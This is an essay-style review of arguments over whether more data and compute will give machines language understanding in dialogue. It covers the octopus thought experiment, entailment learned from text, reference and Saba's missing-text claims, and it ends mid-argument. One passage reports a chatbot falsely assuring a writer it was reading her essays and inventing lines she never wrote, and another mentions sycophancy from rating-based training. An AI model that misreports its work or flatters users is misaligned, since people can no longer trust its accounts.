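# Will More Data and Compute Solve Language Understanding in Dialogue?

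## The claim and three ways to read it

The scaling claim is that more training data and more computation are enough to make machines understand language in dialogue. Researchers have been trying to build a machine that can hold a conversation since the first computers, through several rounds of investment and disappointment. Engineers have often explained the disappointments by saying that the methods are sound and only lack resources.

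Peter Wallis, a dialogue researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University, rejects the claim. Wallis (2022), in *An Enactivist account of Mind Reading in Natural Language Understanding*, allows that machine learning "might deliver the goods one day". But Amazon had already been selling the Echo, its Alexa smart speaker, for years, and Wallis found the promise that more data or computing would solve the problem "becoming tired". He holds instead that language is built from behaviours and that words that name things come later (the behaviour-first view).

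Taken alone, the remark about the Echo is a weak argument. The Echo still could not converse after time had passed, but its design in those years used a fixed set of commands. That design might explain its limits, in which case they are little evidence of what more data would do for a different design.

### Where the claim came from

According to Wallis, until about 1990 researchers mostly tried to translate sentences into explicit representations of their meaning, close to formal logic. They divided the work into stages: speech recognition, word structure, grammar, semantics, pragmatics (how context shapes what a speaker means) and knowledge of the world. The early stages remove information from an utterance and tidy it up, but the last two have to add information that the words do not contain, and the programme stalled there. Wallis regards Cyc, a long and expensive project to write down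 common-sense knowledge for machines, as a fair test with a negative result.

In the 1990s the field turned to statistics. The Message Understanding Conferences, which the US defence research agency DARPA organised, pushed researchers towards shallow, data-driven methods for pulling facts out of text. Speech recognition and machine translation also replaced hand-written rules with probabilities estimated from large collections of examples. In 2009 three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" that simple models with a great deal of data tend to beat elaborate models with less. Ten years later Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", a line that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues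 (2022) quote in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* On this view, whatever linguists build into a system by hand will eventually lose to a general learning method with more data and a bigger model.

In 2020, researchers measured how prediction improves with size, and later claims were bolder. In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then an executive at the AI company DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, which is a broader goal than conversation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who recorded the remark, replied that past gains do not guarantee further ones. Data or computing power might run out, or performance on some important tasks might not improve with size.

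The statistical turn also weakened the link between building a system and explaining language. Popescu-Belis (2026) observes in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* that someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time, but it is much less obvious that someone who can build a chatbot understands how language works. He concludes that progress in language technology has not substantially deepened our knowledge of how human minds process language. Wallis makes the same complaint from the engineer's side, objecting that advocates of machine learning treat understanding as a black box for which they need no theory. Anyone judging the machines therefore has to rely largely on what they do, though this lack of theory is not evidence that the machines fail.

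### How the two kinds of system work

The original Alexa was a pipeline assistant. Suppose a user says "I want to fly to London next Tuesday". A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a classifier sorts the text into one of a fixed list of command types, called intents, in this case booking a flight. Each intent has a form with slots, such as destination and date. Extraction rules fill these two slots with "London" and "next Tuesday". If a slot stays empty, the assistant speaks a prompt that a designer wrote in advance, such as "Where do you want to fly to?" Once the form is complete, the software books the flight and reads out a confirmation.

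"London" may refer to a city, to the British government or to Heathrow Airport. The word itself is form in the linguist's sense, the observable text or sound, and its meaning is whatever links it to the world or to what the speaker is doing. In a slot for flight destinations, "London" means the airport because, as Wallis notes, planes need airports. The designer supplied that link by deciding what the slot was for. This design is rigid, and Wallis describes deployed systems of this type as over-committed because, after the software has selected a form to fill in, a user who changes their mind often has to start over.

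An intent also differs from an intention, which in the everyday sense is what a speaker is trying to do by saying something. A person who asks when the Madrid flight lands may want to meet a friend, complain about a delay, or settle a bet. A pipeline assistant assigns the question the same intent in all three cases.

A language model has no such list. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the field's definition of a language model as a machine-learning system optimised to predict the next word in a sequence. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. In a conversation, the model takes the text so far as its input, produces a likely next piece, adds that piece to the input and repeats until the reply is complete. If a user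 says "cheeseburger" halfway through booking a flight, the word does not match a pipeline assistant's slot, but a language model can continue from it and may well ask whether the user is hungry. To book anything, though, the model needs software that connects its output to a booking system.

### What a conversation asks of the listener

Wallis illustrates the difficulty of dialogue with an everyday British exchange. A customer walks into a corner shop and says, "Excuse me. Do you sell stamps?" The person behind the counter replies, "First or second class?", meaning the faster or the slower post. Neither person is confused, but a program that decoded both sentences perfectly would have a yes-or-no question about the shop's stock, followed by a fragment that is neither yes nor no.

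Conversation analysis studies recorded natural talk turn by turn. Many turns come in adjacency pairs, which are two turns that normally go together, such as two greetings or a question and its answer. People hardly notice a turn that completes a pair. If a turn does not complete the pair, the listener tries to work out why the speaker said it, which analysts call accounting for the turn. If that fails too, the speaker risks sanction, which means the listener gets annoyed and begins to withdraw. "First or second class?" does not complete the pair, but the customer accounts for it so easily that the missing "yes" never becomes a problem.

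One explanation of how the customer works this out is that people have a theory of other minds and reason through it: the shopkeeper thinks I want stamps, has some, is willing to sell them, and needs to know which kind. Another is that the customer imagines standing behind the counter and concludes that there must be stamps, because the question would otherwise be pointless. Engineers have built dialogue systems on the first kind of reasoning. Wallis describes the algorithms that come out of either approach as wonderfully complex, and he came to doubt that people reason in either way. A defender of scaling could reply more simply that shops sell stamps every day, and a system with enough examples of people buying things might learn what usually follows without deriving it from first principles.

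The exchange also builds common ground, which is what the people in a conversation have established that they both know. After two turns, customer and shopkeeper both know that the shop has stamps and that the customer wants some, so "Six, please" will now make sense. If the customer had misheard and asked "Sorry, first or second what?", that would have been a repair, an attempt to fix a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, follows the psychologist Herbert Clark in treating this joint management of common ground as central to understanding. A relevant next turn is also evidence of understanding. The shopkeeper shows that they understood the request by asking about the class of stamp.

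Schlangen's larger complaint is about what researchers measure. Face-to-face talk is the basic use of language, and children learn it first, moving on to formal writing later, with schooling. Language technology has gone in the opposite direction. The large general benchmarks of 2023 tested language with little interaction and little shared context. On one of them, SuperGLUE, the best system had by then scored 91.3 against an estimated 89.8 for people, yet few researchers concluded that machines had achieved general language understanding. Such a score supports the scaling claim much more for isolated text than for conversation in the corner shop.

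### Three readings of "understanding"

People who argue about whether scale will "solve understanding" often have different achievements in mind. Three of them need separating:

1. Task success: the system does what the user wanted.
2. Conversational competence: the system takes part in conversation as a competent person would, which includes accounting for odd turns, repairing trouble and keeping track of common ground.
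3. Meaning for the system: the words it uses mean something to it, and do not merely mean something to the people who read or hear them.

Suppose a cook tells a kitchen speaker to set a timer for the eggs. The speaker asks how long, and the cook says "Soft." A pipeline assistant with a slot for minutes asks again how long. The cook says "Six minutes", and the timer rings six minutes later. The assistant has completed the task, but through a conversation no competent person would have had. Now suppose the speaker runs a language model that nobody has connected to the timer. It replies "Soft it is, six minutes from now", as a friend might, but the timer never starts and the eggs boil hard. With the timer connected, both the task and the conversation go well. Whether "soft" means anything to a system that has never touched an egg is still an open question, and none of these outcomes settles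 it.

Much of the dispute over language models is about how conversational competence relates to meaning. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that the title is true and that linguists should accept it. He holds that if a model can pass the Turing test while violating a favoured theory of grammar, that counts against the theory. In the test, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it. He is answering critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who call the models "stochastic parrots" that handle the form of language with neither understanding nor any intention to communicate. Both sides could be right if a model can use language skilfully without meaning anything by it, but not if skilled use is all that meaning amounts to. This disagreement is philosophical, so another hundredfold increase in data would not resolve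 it.

Schlangen makes a related distinction between understanding as an inner process and understanding as a social one. An examiner treats a correct answer as a sign of a process inside the system. In ordinary life, people treat it more like a promise. They want to know why the speaker said it and who will take responsibility if the reasons turn out to be bad. Schlangen doubts that this kind of commitment can ever be separated from human involvement. If he is right, better replies alone would not make a system fully competent in conversation.

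### Two strengths of the claim

The scaling claim also has a narrow and a broad form. In the narrow form, more data and computation are enough, with no change to the design or the training method. Wallis called this version tired. In the broad form, scale is enough when combined with further training, tools and new designs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes optimists as holding the broad form. They expect current architectures to be enough if developers scale them up, improve the design incrementally and add "appropriate scaffolding", such as tool use, document retrieval and step-by-step reasoning. The same work separates the question of whether scaling will keep producing gains from the question of whether those gains lead to the intended goal. For example, a model could keep getting better at predicting text without getting better at noticing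 that a caller has given up.

Stronger and weaker versions of the claim need different evidence. A successful voice assistant that combines a language model with extensive further training and a dozen connected tools supports the broad claim. It is little evidence for or against the narrow one unless someone compares it with a system that has the same scale but lacks the additions. The broad claim can also become too easy to defend. If any new design counts as an addition to scale, the claim is only that engineers will eventually solve the problem somehow, and even Wallis might agree with that.

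### What researchers believe

Fewer researchers have believed the scaling claim than its reputation suggests. In May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), about 5% of those eligible. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with the narrow claim in a strong form, that with the computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" will be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Only 17% agreed. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey. 50% thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, and 51% thought the same of expert-designed built-in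 assumptions.

The same people were much more willing to credit models with understanding. 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computation, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The figure rose to 67% for models that also learn from sources such as images or sensor data, so the kind of data mattered to many respondents as well as the amount. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed about text-only models, compared with 31% in Europe. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. The 51% therefore very likely includes both people who had conversational competence in mind and people who meant something deeper.

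By the winter of 2024–25, researchers seemed more willing to credit language models with some understanding of language. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) collected complete answers from 303 researchers in several fields. When asked which criteria of intelligence current systems lack, only 36% ticked language understanding, while 59% ticked reasoning. Højer and colleagues see a change since the even split of 2022. The comparison is loose, because the questions differ and researchers who left the box unticked did not necessarily think that current systems understand language. In the same survey, 29% agreed that current systems are intelligent, and 40% expected future systems "based on similar technology" to be. Computational linguists were among the most sceptical, and about 86% of them said current systems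 are not intelligent.

Other surveys cover AGI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report that included a survey of the research community. The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. These figures bear only indirectly on dialogue, because a researcher may doubt that scale will produce AGI and still expect it to produce a system that can handle a simple dialogue, such as selling stamps.

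Survey results also depend on who answers. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which themes to answer, and only 31% took the questions on embodied AI, so a reported percentage may come from a fraction of the sample. Academics also outnumbered people from industry in both the 2022 survey and the one by Højer and colleagues. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University explained the gap between the views of universities and companies by saying that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies betting on them (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming into view*). All of these respondents answered by early 2025, so their answers don't take into account any systems released since.

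## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

About half of the researchers in the 2022 survey thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument against this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argued that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning, no matter how much form it is trained on. If they are right, more text cannot teach meaning to a system trained on text alone, and the narrow scaling claim is false for any kind of understanding that requires meaning in their sense.

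### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is what a person says or writes and i is what they use it to convey. In the corner shop, e is "Do you sell stamps?" and i is roughly the customer's wish to buy some. The intent concerns something outside language, and a listener understands the utterance by working out i from e. On this definition, a system could learn every connection between words without learning what any of them mean.

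In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but has never seen either island taps the cable. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies, so it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A invents a catapult for throwing coconuts, sends instructions, and asks how B's copy turned out. The octopus knows which words tend to appear near "coconut" and "rope", but it could not pick out a coconut, let alone build the catapult. It might get away with vague praise here, but that would not help if a bear attacked A and A asked what to do with only a few sticks.

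The story illustrates Bender and Koller's argument that meaning links form to something outside language. The training data contain only form, so a learner cannot get the link from them. They add two other cases. In one, a model trains on the text of Java programs, without their inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous because the training data so obviously lack what the model would need. More data of the same kind would not supply it, however long the octopus listened.

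The last step is weak because a learner can sometimes infer what the data do not contain. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare the task to inferring a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Gravity produced those measurements without appearing in them, just as human thoughts about the world produced the text. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues concluded that nobody had a definitive reason to think such models could never achieve understanding, though it was far from obvious that they would.

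Of the three readings of understanding, the argument mainly addresses meaning for the system, but it also makes a prediction about conversational competence. People constantly form new intents, so Bender and Koller expected that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, and would eventually be exposed. This prediction has held up badly. A current language model gives usable advice about coconut catapults and bears, including in combinations that nobody has written about. The octopus had only two people's chat to learn from, while a language model has had a large share of what people have written about ropes, levers and animals. On Bender and Koller's account, however, that difference in quantity should not matter. Either good replies do not require meaning in their sense, or text supplies more of it than they allowed. They had accepted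 a similar choice about translation. If systems trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on matched pairs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding.

### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller also considered an objection from programming. Public collections of code include unit tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the expected result, so a model trained on them would get information about what some programs do. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to recognise and interpret such tests already has partial symbol grounding, which is the link between a word and the thing or activity it concerns. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could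 achieve with this kind of help.

For Merrill and his co-authors, an assertion tells the learner whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After the line `x = 3`, a programmer may write `assert x == 3`, expecting the check to pass. The English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" does something similar. Merrill and his co-authors give an imaginary learner access to an oracle, a black box that correctly answers any question of this kind. The learner can ask any number of questions but must eventually stop.

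To emulate the semantics of a language, the learner has to turn each expression into an internal representation. A second procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, then takes two representations and a context, and has to answer "same" exactly when the two expressions have the same value in that context. The learner does not need to know what a number is to do this, but it has to succeed for every language in a given class without knowing beforehand which one it is learning.

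Suppose the language consists of whole numbers and the plus sign. The expression 2+6 has the value 8 wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each one equals 2+6. The oracle answers "no" until the learner reaches 8, where it stops and stores that string's position. For 5+3 it also stops at 8, and for 4+5 it stops at 9. The learner can then tell whether two expressions are equal in every context by comparing their stored positions. The search always ends because the learner will at worst reach the expression it started with. Merrill and colleagues prove that this method works for every language in which an expression has the same value in all the contexts where it can occur, a property they call strong transparency.

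An expression with a variable can have different values in different contexts. For example, `x + 6` equals 8 after `x = 2` and 11 after `x = 5`, so no single position in the list can represent it. The learner could still handle this by storing the instruction "find x in the context and add 6" for the second procedure to apply. Emulation becomes impossible when the value depends on something the learner cannot determine with any finite number of questions.

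The proof uses programs that check whether n is smaller than M. Each program specifies n, but M is a fixed value that the learner does not know, and it may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks whether `n < M` has the same value as `True` when n is 1, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case `n < M` would be false when n is 1,001. Asking about a larger n doesn't help, because M could still be a finite number above the largest n tried. Whenever the learner stops asking, it will have stored the same representation for two languages that give different answers for some larger n.

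Merrill and his co-authors compare M to a cryptographic key that a learner needs to understand the language. But the obstacle is that the learner has only finite evidence, and that would still be true if it could run the programs. Running them for n = 1, 10 and 1,000 gives the same three answers as the oracle did. Only a learner with access to M itself would be better off. The difficulty also shrinks quickly when n has a limit. If n never exceeds a million, a learner can find out all it needs about M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to think that contact with the world would succeed where text fails.

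Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold for them. Real text breaks several of their assumptions:

- The oracle answers every question truthfully. Writers make mistakes, lie, and leave out what everyone knows (the AI researcher Walid Saba builds a separate argument on that omission).
- In the model, the surrounding text fixes what an expression refers to. In English, the reference of "that" or "the dog" often depends on what is in the room.
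- The model has one consistent source of assertions, whereas a large collection of text has many authors with different beliefs. If an assertion shows only that some author would accept it, even an unlimited supply may not settle whether two expressions match.
- Emulation allows no errors. People misjudge whether two descriptions fit the same thing, and nobody concludes from this that they do not understand English.

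The first three differences make learning from real text harder than learning from the oracle. The last makes the standard stricter than the one people apply to each other. The theorem is about isolated expressions, and Merrill and his co-authors leave dialogue, including the octopus's situation, as an open problem.

### Whether text shows what follows from what

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more hopeful result about entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat". Recognizing entailment is a traditional test of semantic competence, and a model trained on text has a chance of learning it because entailment is a relation between sentences.

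Their simplest proof assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Suppose John has zero, one, two or three cats, each equally likely, and a speaker who knows the number can say "at least two cats", "a cat" or "three cats", or stop talking. Counting silence, the speaker has three truthful options if John has two cats and four if he has three. The chance of hearing "at least two cats" followed by "a cat" is ¼ × (⅓)² + ¼ × (¼)², or about 4.3%. The chance of hearing "at least two cats" twice is the same, because "a cat" is true whenever "at least two cats" is. The chance of hearing "at least two cats" followed by "three cats" is only about 1.6%. In general, x entails y exactly when p(x, y) = p(x, x), where p is the probability of the two sentences occurring in that order. Anyone who knew all the probabilities could therefore work out which sentences entail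 which, without any experience of cats.

Real speakers also try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. For speakers who weigh information against effort, the test becomes

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the speaker stops. If x entails y, then saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. An erratum later added that the equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x.

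Applying the test by counting sentences would take a lot of data. Pairs of four-word sentences would require about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Ten-word sentences would require about 10^17, ten million times as many. Marcus took this as a sign that there might not be enough data in the world for scaling to work, but warned that the proof made too many assumptions to be treated as conclusive. The estimate applies to counting, however, and a neural network can assign probabilities to sentences it has never seen. It was an open question whether those probabilities were accurate enough for the test, and Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen doubted at the time that they were.

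*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities separated entailment from non-entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly. On the broad collections, models that predicted text better also did better on entailment. The researchers followed one model through training, and its performance on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

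Surprisingly, the test worked in reverse. Under the theory, a speaker who has said "I have two cats" should rarely add "I have a cat", but the models tended to assign entailed sentences higher probabilities than others. Sentences built around "and" and "or" did follow the original theory. The researchers looked for an explanation by searching books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that the five before them already entailed. After checking by hand, they found rates between 0.24% and 1.88%, where the theory predicted at most a few in 100,000. About 44% of these sentences repeated something and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer who had complained about a lemon in the beer added that it was "Not an orange- a lemon." People repeat themselves for emphasis and spell out their conclusions, which the theory's idealised speakers never do. Errors in the models' probabilities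 could also explain part of the reversal.

These results count against the strongest version of Bender and Koller's claim. Text carries information about what follows from what, and better predictors pick up more of it, which is modest evidence for scaling. But a model could learn that "two cats" entails "a cat" and still have no way to connect the word "cat" to actual cats.

### Meaning without reference

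Piantadosi and Hill argue that this gap matters less than it seems. In their view, Bender and Koller assume that the key to meaning is reference, the link from a word to the thing it picks out. Yet "justice" has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" could not have one. Reference does not fully explain even "postage stamp", because stamps could take so many forms. A country could make its stamps from glass or make them too small to see, and intelligent ants might use a scent. People would recognise all of these as stamps, although they have never considered most of them. The role of a stamp stays the same in every case: someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered.

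Conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, which text might reveal. On this view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Similarly, people who did not know that water is H₂O lacked part of the meaning of "water", but their word was still meaningful. The theory also implies that to determine what a model means, one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other, because looking at its training data or design is not enough.

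Some studies have examined the representations that models learn. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, such as which colours are close to each other. In another study, a few examples that tied words to the world were enough to align a model's internal structure with the real one. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick likewise holds that researchers should study the representations instead of relying on thought experiments alone.

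However, the same set of relations between words can fit different things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have said all the same things about "water", but the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, but it means that something other than relations between words must fix reference.

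### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a word's history determines what it refers to. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke has never met Peano and has no substantial true beliefs about him, because his only source is one mistaken sentence he has just read. His word still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. In the same way, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to those who can.

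A language model's training text has this kind of history too, because it consists of words that people have used to talk about things. Mandelkern and Linzen then ask whether the model counts as a member of the community. They think its ordinary use of language is a reason to say it does, but they do not claim to have a decisive argument.

Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is compatible with much of Bender and Koller's. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the link between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words have that link, even if the model has not learned it. A model's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model could not recognise one. Its words would then be more than marks that happen to look like language, but the model still could not help anyone who needed a coconut identified.

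New names are harder to explain if a language model is like a library, passing on content that people put there. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, 2024) describes a task in which GPT-4 had to invent a name for a real historical figure and then describe that person's life. It produced "Marion Starlight", with a biography that fits the French revolutionary Robespierre. The model could not have borrowed the name's reference from earlier users, because there were none. If the name refers to Robespierre, Lederman and Mahowald argue, the model must have intended it to, which is more than a library can do.

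### Meaningful words without a speaker who means them

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that the name needs no such intention. If a person with a poor memory gave the same biography while thinking of a different revolutionary, the text would still be about Robespierre. They trace the wider dispute to three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have none. Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim. Bender et al., in the "stochastic parrots" paper, reject the first, while the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent.

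Stone and Stojnić draw their evidence from human mistakes. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has given a false answer, because "rats" keeps its usual meaning even when the speaker didn't intend to say it. They argue that a word gets its meaning from convention and history, provided that the right kind of process selected it. People select words automatically from a mental vocabulary. A language model learns to distinguish the "racket" that appears near "tennis" from the one that appears near "din", and its output depends on which of them is active. Gusts of wind and waves on sand involve no such selection.

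They also point out that critics who call a chatbot's output false are accepting that it means something. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It assured her that it was reading every word, when it had not retrieved the texts, and its replies included lines she had never written.

This sets a low bar, as Stone and Stojnić stress. A simple program that stitched together retrieved passages would also pass. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything. The answer depends on a distinction that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) draws between what an expression means in a language and what a speaker intends by it. A chatbot's sentence can therefore have a public meaning, which does not depend on how one reader takes it, without meaning anything to the chatbot. For most practical purposes,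 such as deciding whether a travel assistant has given the right departure time, public meaning is enough.

### When the training data include more than text

Developers now also train leading models on images and sound, on human ratings of their answers, and on the results of actions such as running a program. Bender and Koller argued only about systems that learn from form alone. They exempted systems whose data pair text with photographs, record whether a conversation succeeded, or label relations between sentences, and they accepted that such systems might learn some meaning. Their argument therefore cannot show that current models lack meaning, but the success of those models does not refute it either, because nobody can tell from the finished system how much the text contributed.

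The additions fill different gaps. Training a model by running code gives it information about what programs do, which the Java example lacked. Captioned photographs supply what the jumping dogs example lacked. Neither shows what a speaker is trying to achieve. A caption connects "stamp" with a small square of paper, but a person who asks about stamps at a counter is not describing anything. Bender and Koller's evidence from child development also suggests that pictures are not enough. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television. Television has pictures and sound, but no person who attends to the same thing as the child and responds. However, this evidence is about children, and a machine with vastly more data might learn without such a person.

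Ratings come closer to intentions, because people tend to prefer answers that give them what they wanted. Stone and Stojnić object that the ratings capture the average preferences of paid raters, not the attitudes of the user in the conversation. One known side effect of training on ratings is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Stone and Stojnić add that retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning make it harder to attribute communicative intentions to a system, because they make the basis of its choices less transparent. The same kind of reward still guides what the model selects. Their objection has less force where the reward depends on whether a task succeeded. A system rewarded for booking the flight the user wanted has to respond to what the user wanted, at least within that task. That leaves open whether the system has an intention. Schlangen suggests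 that language models may turn out to be able to model understanding without understanding anything themselves. Wallis, by contrast, claims that language models have no symbol grounding problem.

The scaling claim depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. If the colour studies are representative, text supplies much of the structure, and a small amount of contact with the world connects it to what the words refer to. That would fit the broad claim, which allows for new kinds of training. The narrow claim can count images and recordings as more data, but not ratings or the results of actions, because training on those changes the method. Bender and Koller's argument about intents is the part of their case that holds up best. A recording of the corner shop contains the question about stamps, the shopkeeper's reply and the sale, but not the customer's reason for asking, which a learner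 has to infer from what people do next.

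## Can what speakers leave unsaid be learned from examples?

Speakers leave out whatever they assume the listener already knows, such as the customer's reason for asking about stamps, and the listener has to fill it in. Walid Saba called this the missing text phenomenon in *On the Winograd Schema* (2018), and concluded that machines could not learn from data to fill in what speakers omit. Unlike Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, this one is fairly easy to check, because we can test whether a machine fills the gaps correctly.

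In one of Saba's examples, Dave wants to be a guitarist because he thinks "it is a great instrument". "It" means the guitar, which the sentence never mentions. A waiter who says "The omelet wants another beer" means the person eating the omelet. If someone read a story about evolution "in the last ten minutes", the phrase describes when they read it, but "in the last ten million years" would describe when the evolution happened. Few linguists would dispute any of this. Saba's controversial claim, in his 2021 Gradient essay *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, is that machines cannot recover what people leave out "because they don't know what we all know".

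But knowledge left out of one sentence may be stated in another. People write in encyclopedias that a guitar is an instrument, and they spell out the obvious when they teach children, argue, or complain that something has gone wrong. Merrill, Wu and colleagues found such redundancy in real text. Saba therefore had to explain why a learner could not collect this knowledge from other sentences, and he gave three reasons.

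### Compression

Learning theorists have proved that, under certain definitions, a pattern is learnable from examples exactly when the examples are compressible. Saba argues that everyday speech is already compressed as far as it will go, so nothing can learn from it. He considers machine learning and understanding contradictory because the first compresses and the second "uncompresses". He presents this argument as a formal proof.

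The proof uses "compression" in two senses. The theorem is about redundancy across a set of examples. Suppose a learner sees a thousand points on a line, red below some unknown threshold and blue above it. It can discard all but the nearest point on each side of the threshold and still recover every colour. Saba's compression is a relation between a single utterance and the thought behind it. A million utterances can be highly repetitive as a set even if each one is terse. Saba says that "we all tend to leave out the same information", which is the kind of regularity a learner needs. English is also not optimally compressed, since ordinary file-compression software shrinks English text to less than half its size.

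Compressing and expanding also go together in practice. Two people with the same codebook can send each other very short messages and expand them on arrival. Training builds something like the codebook from many examples, and the trained model uses it to expand a single utterance. The theorem applies to any learner, so if Saba's argument worked, children could not learn language from what they hear either. He could reply that children get their common sense from living in the world. He may be right, but then the obstacle is where the knowledge comes from rather than compression.

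### Equal values, different meanings

Two expressions can have the same value and still differ in meaning. Logicians call the value the extension and the fuller meaning the intension. In *NL Is Not NLP++*, Saba imagines Mary teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16. The square root of 256 is also 16, but Mary is not teaching him that 7 + 9 = √256. Saba claims that neural networks cannot tell the two cases apart because they work on numbers and so represent only values.

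This argument is wrong about language models, because a model trained on text never receives the value. It receives "16" and "the square root of 256" as different strings that appear in different places, and it represents them differently. Working out that they have the same value is harder, which is why the imaginary learner of Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues needed an oracle. A current language model can easily explain why Mary's brother has not learned anything about square roots, so it does not make the mistake that Saba said it must, though it may still lack concepts in the sense that philosophers care about.

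### Forty million suitcases

Saba's third argument leads to the most specific prediction. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Changing "small" to "big" makes "it" refer to the trophy. Saba says that opposites such as "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts equally often, so statistics cannot separate the two sentences.

Saba's 2018 paper describes how a program might still use statistics to work out what "it" refers to. The program can replace "it" with each candidate and check whether "because the suitcase was too small" is more likely than "because the trophy was too small". Saba objects that the program would have to do this separately for every variation of the sentence. The answer can change if "because" becomes "although" or "did not fit" becomes "did fit", and the trophy could be a laptop and the suitcase a bag. He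 estimated that learning this one pattern would take hundreds of millions of examples, and in The Gradient he gave a figure of about 40 million. He does not show the calculation, but one way to get 40 million is to combine two adjectives, two conjunctions, two verb forms, 2,000 objects and 2,500 containers.

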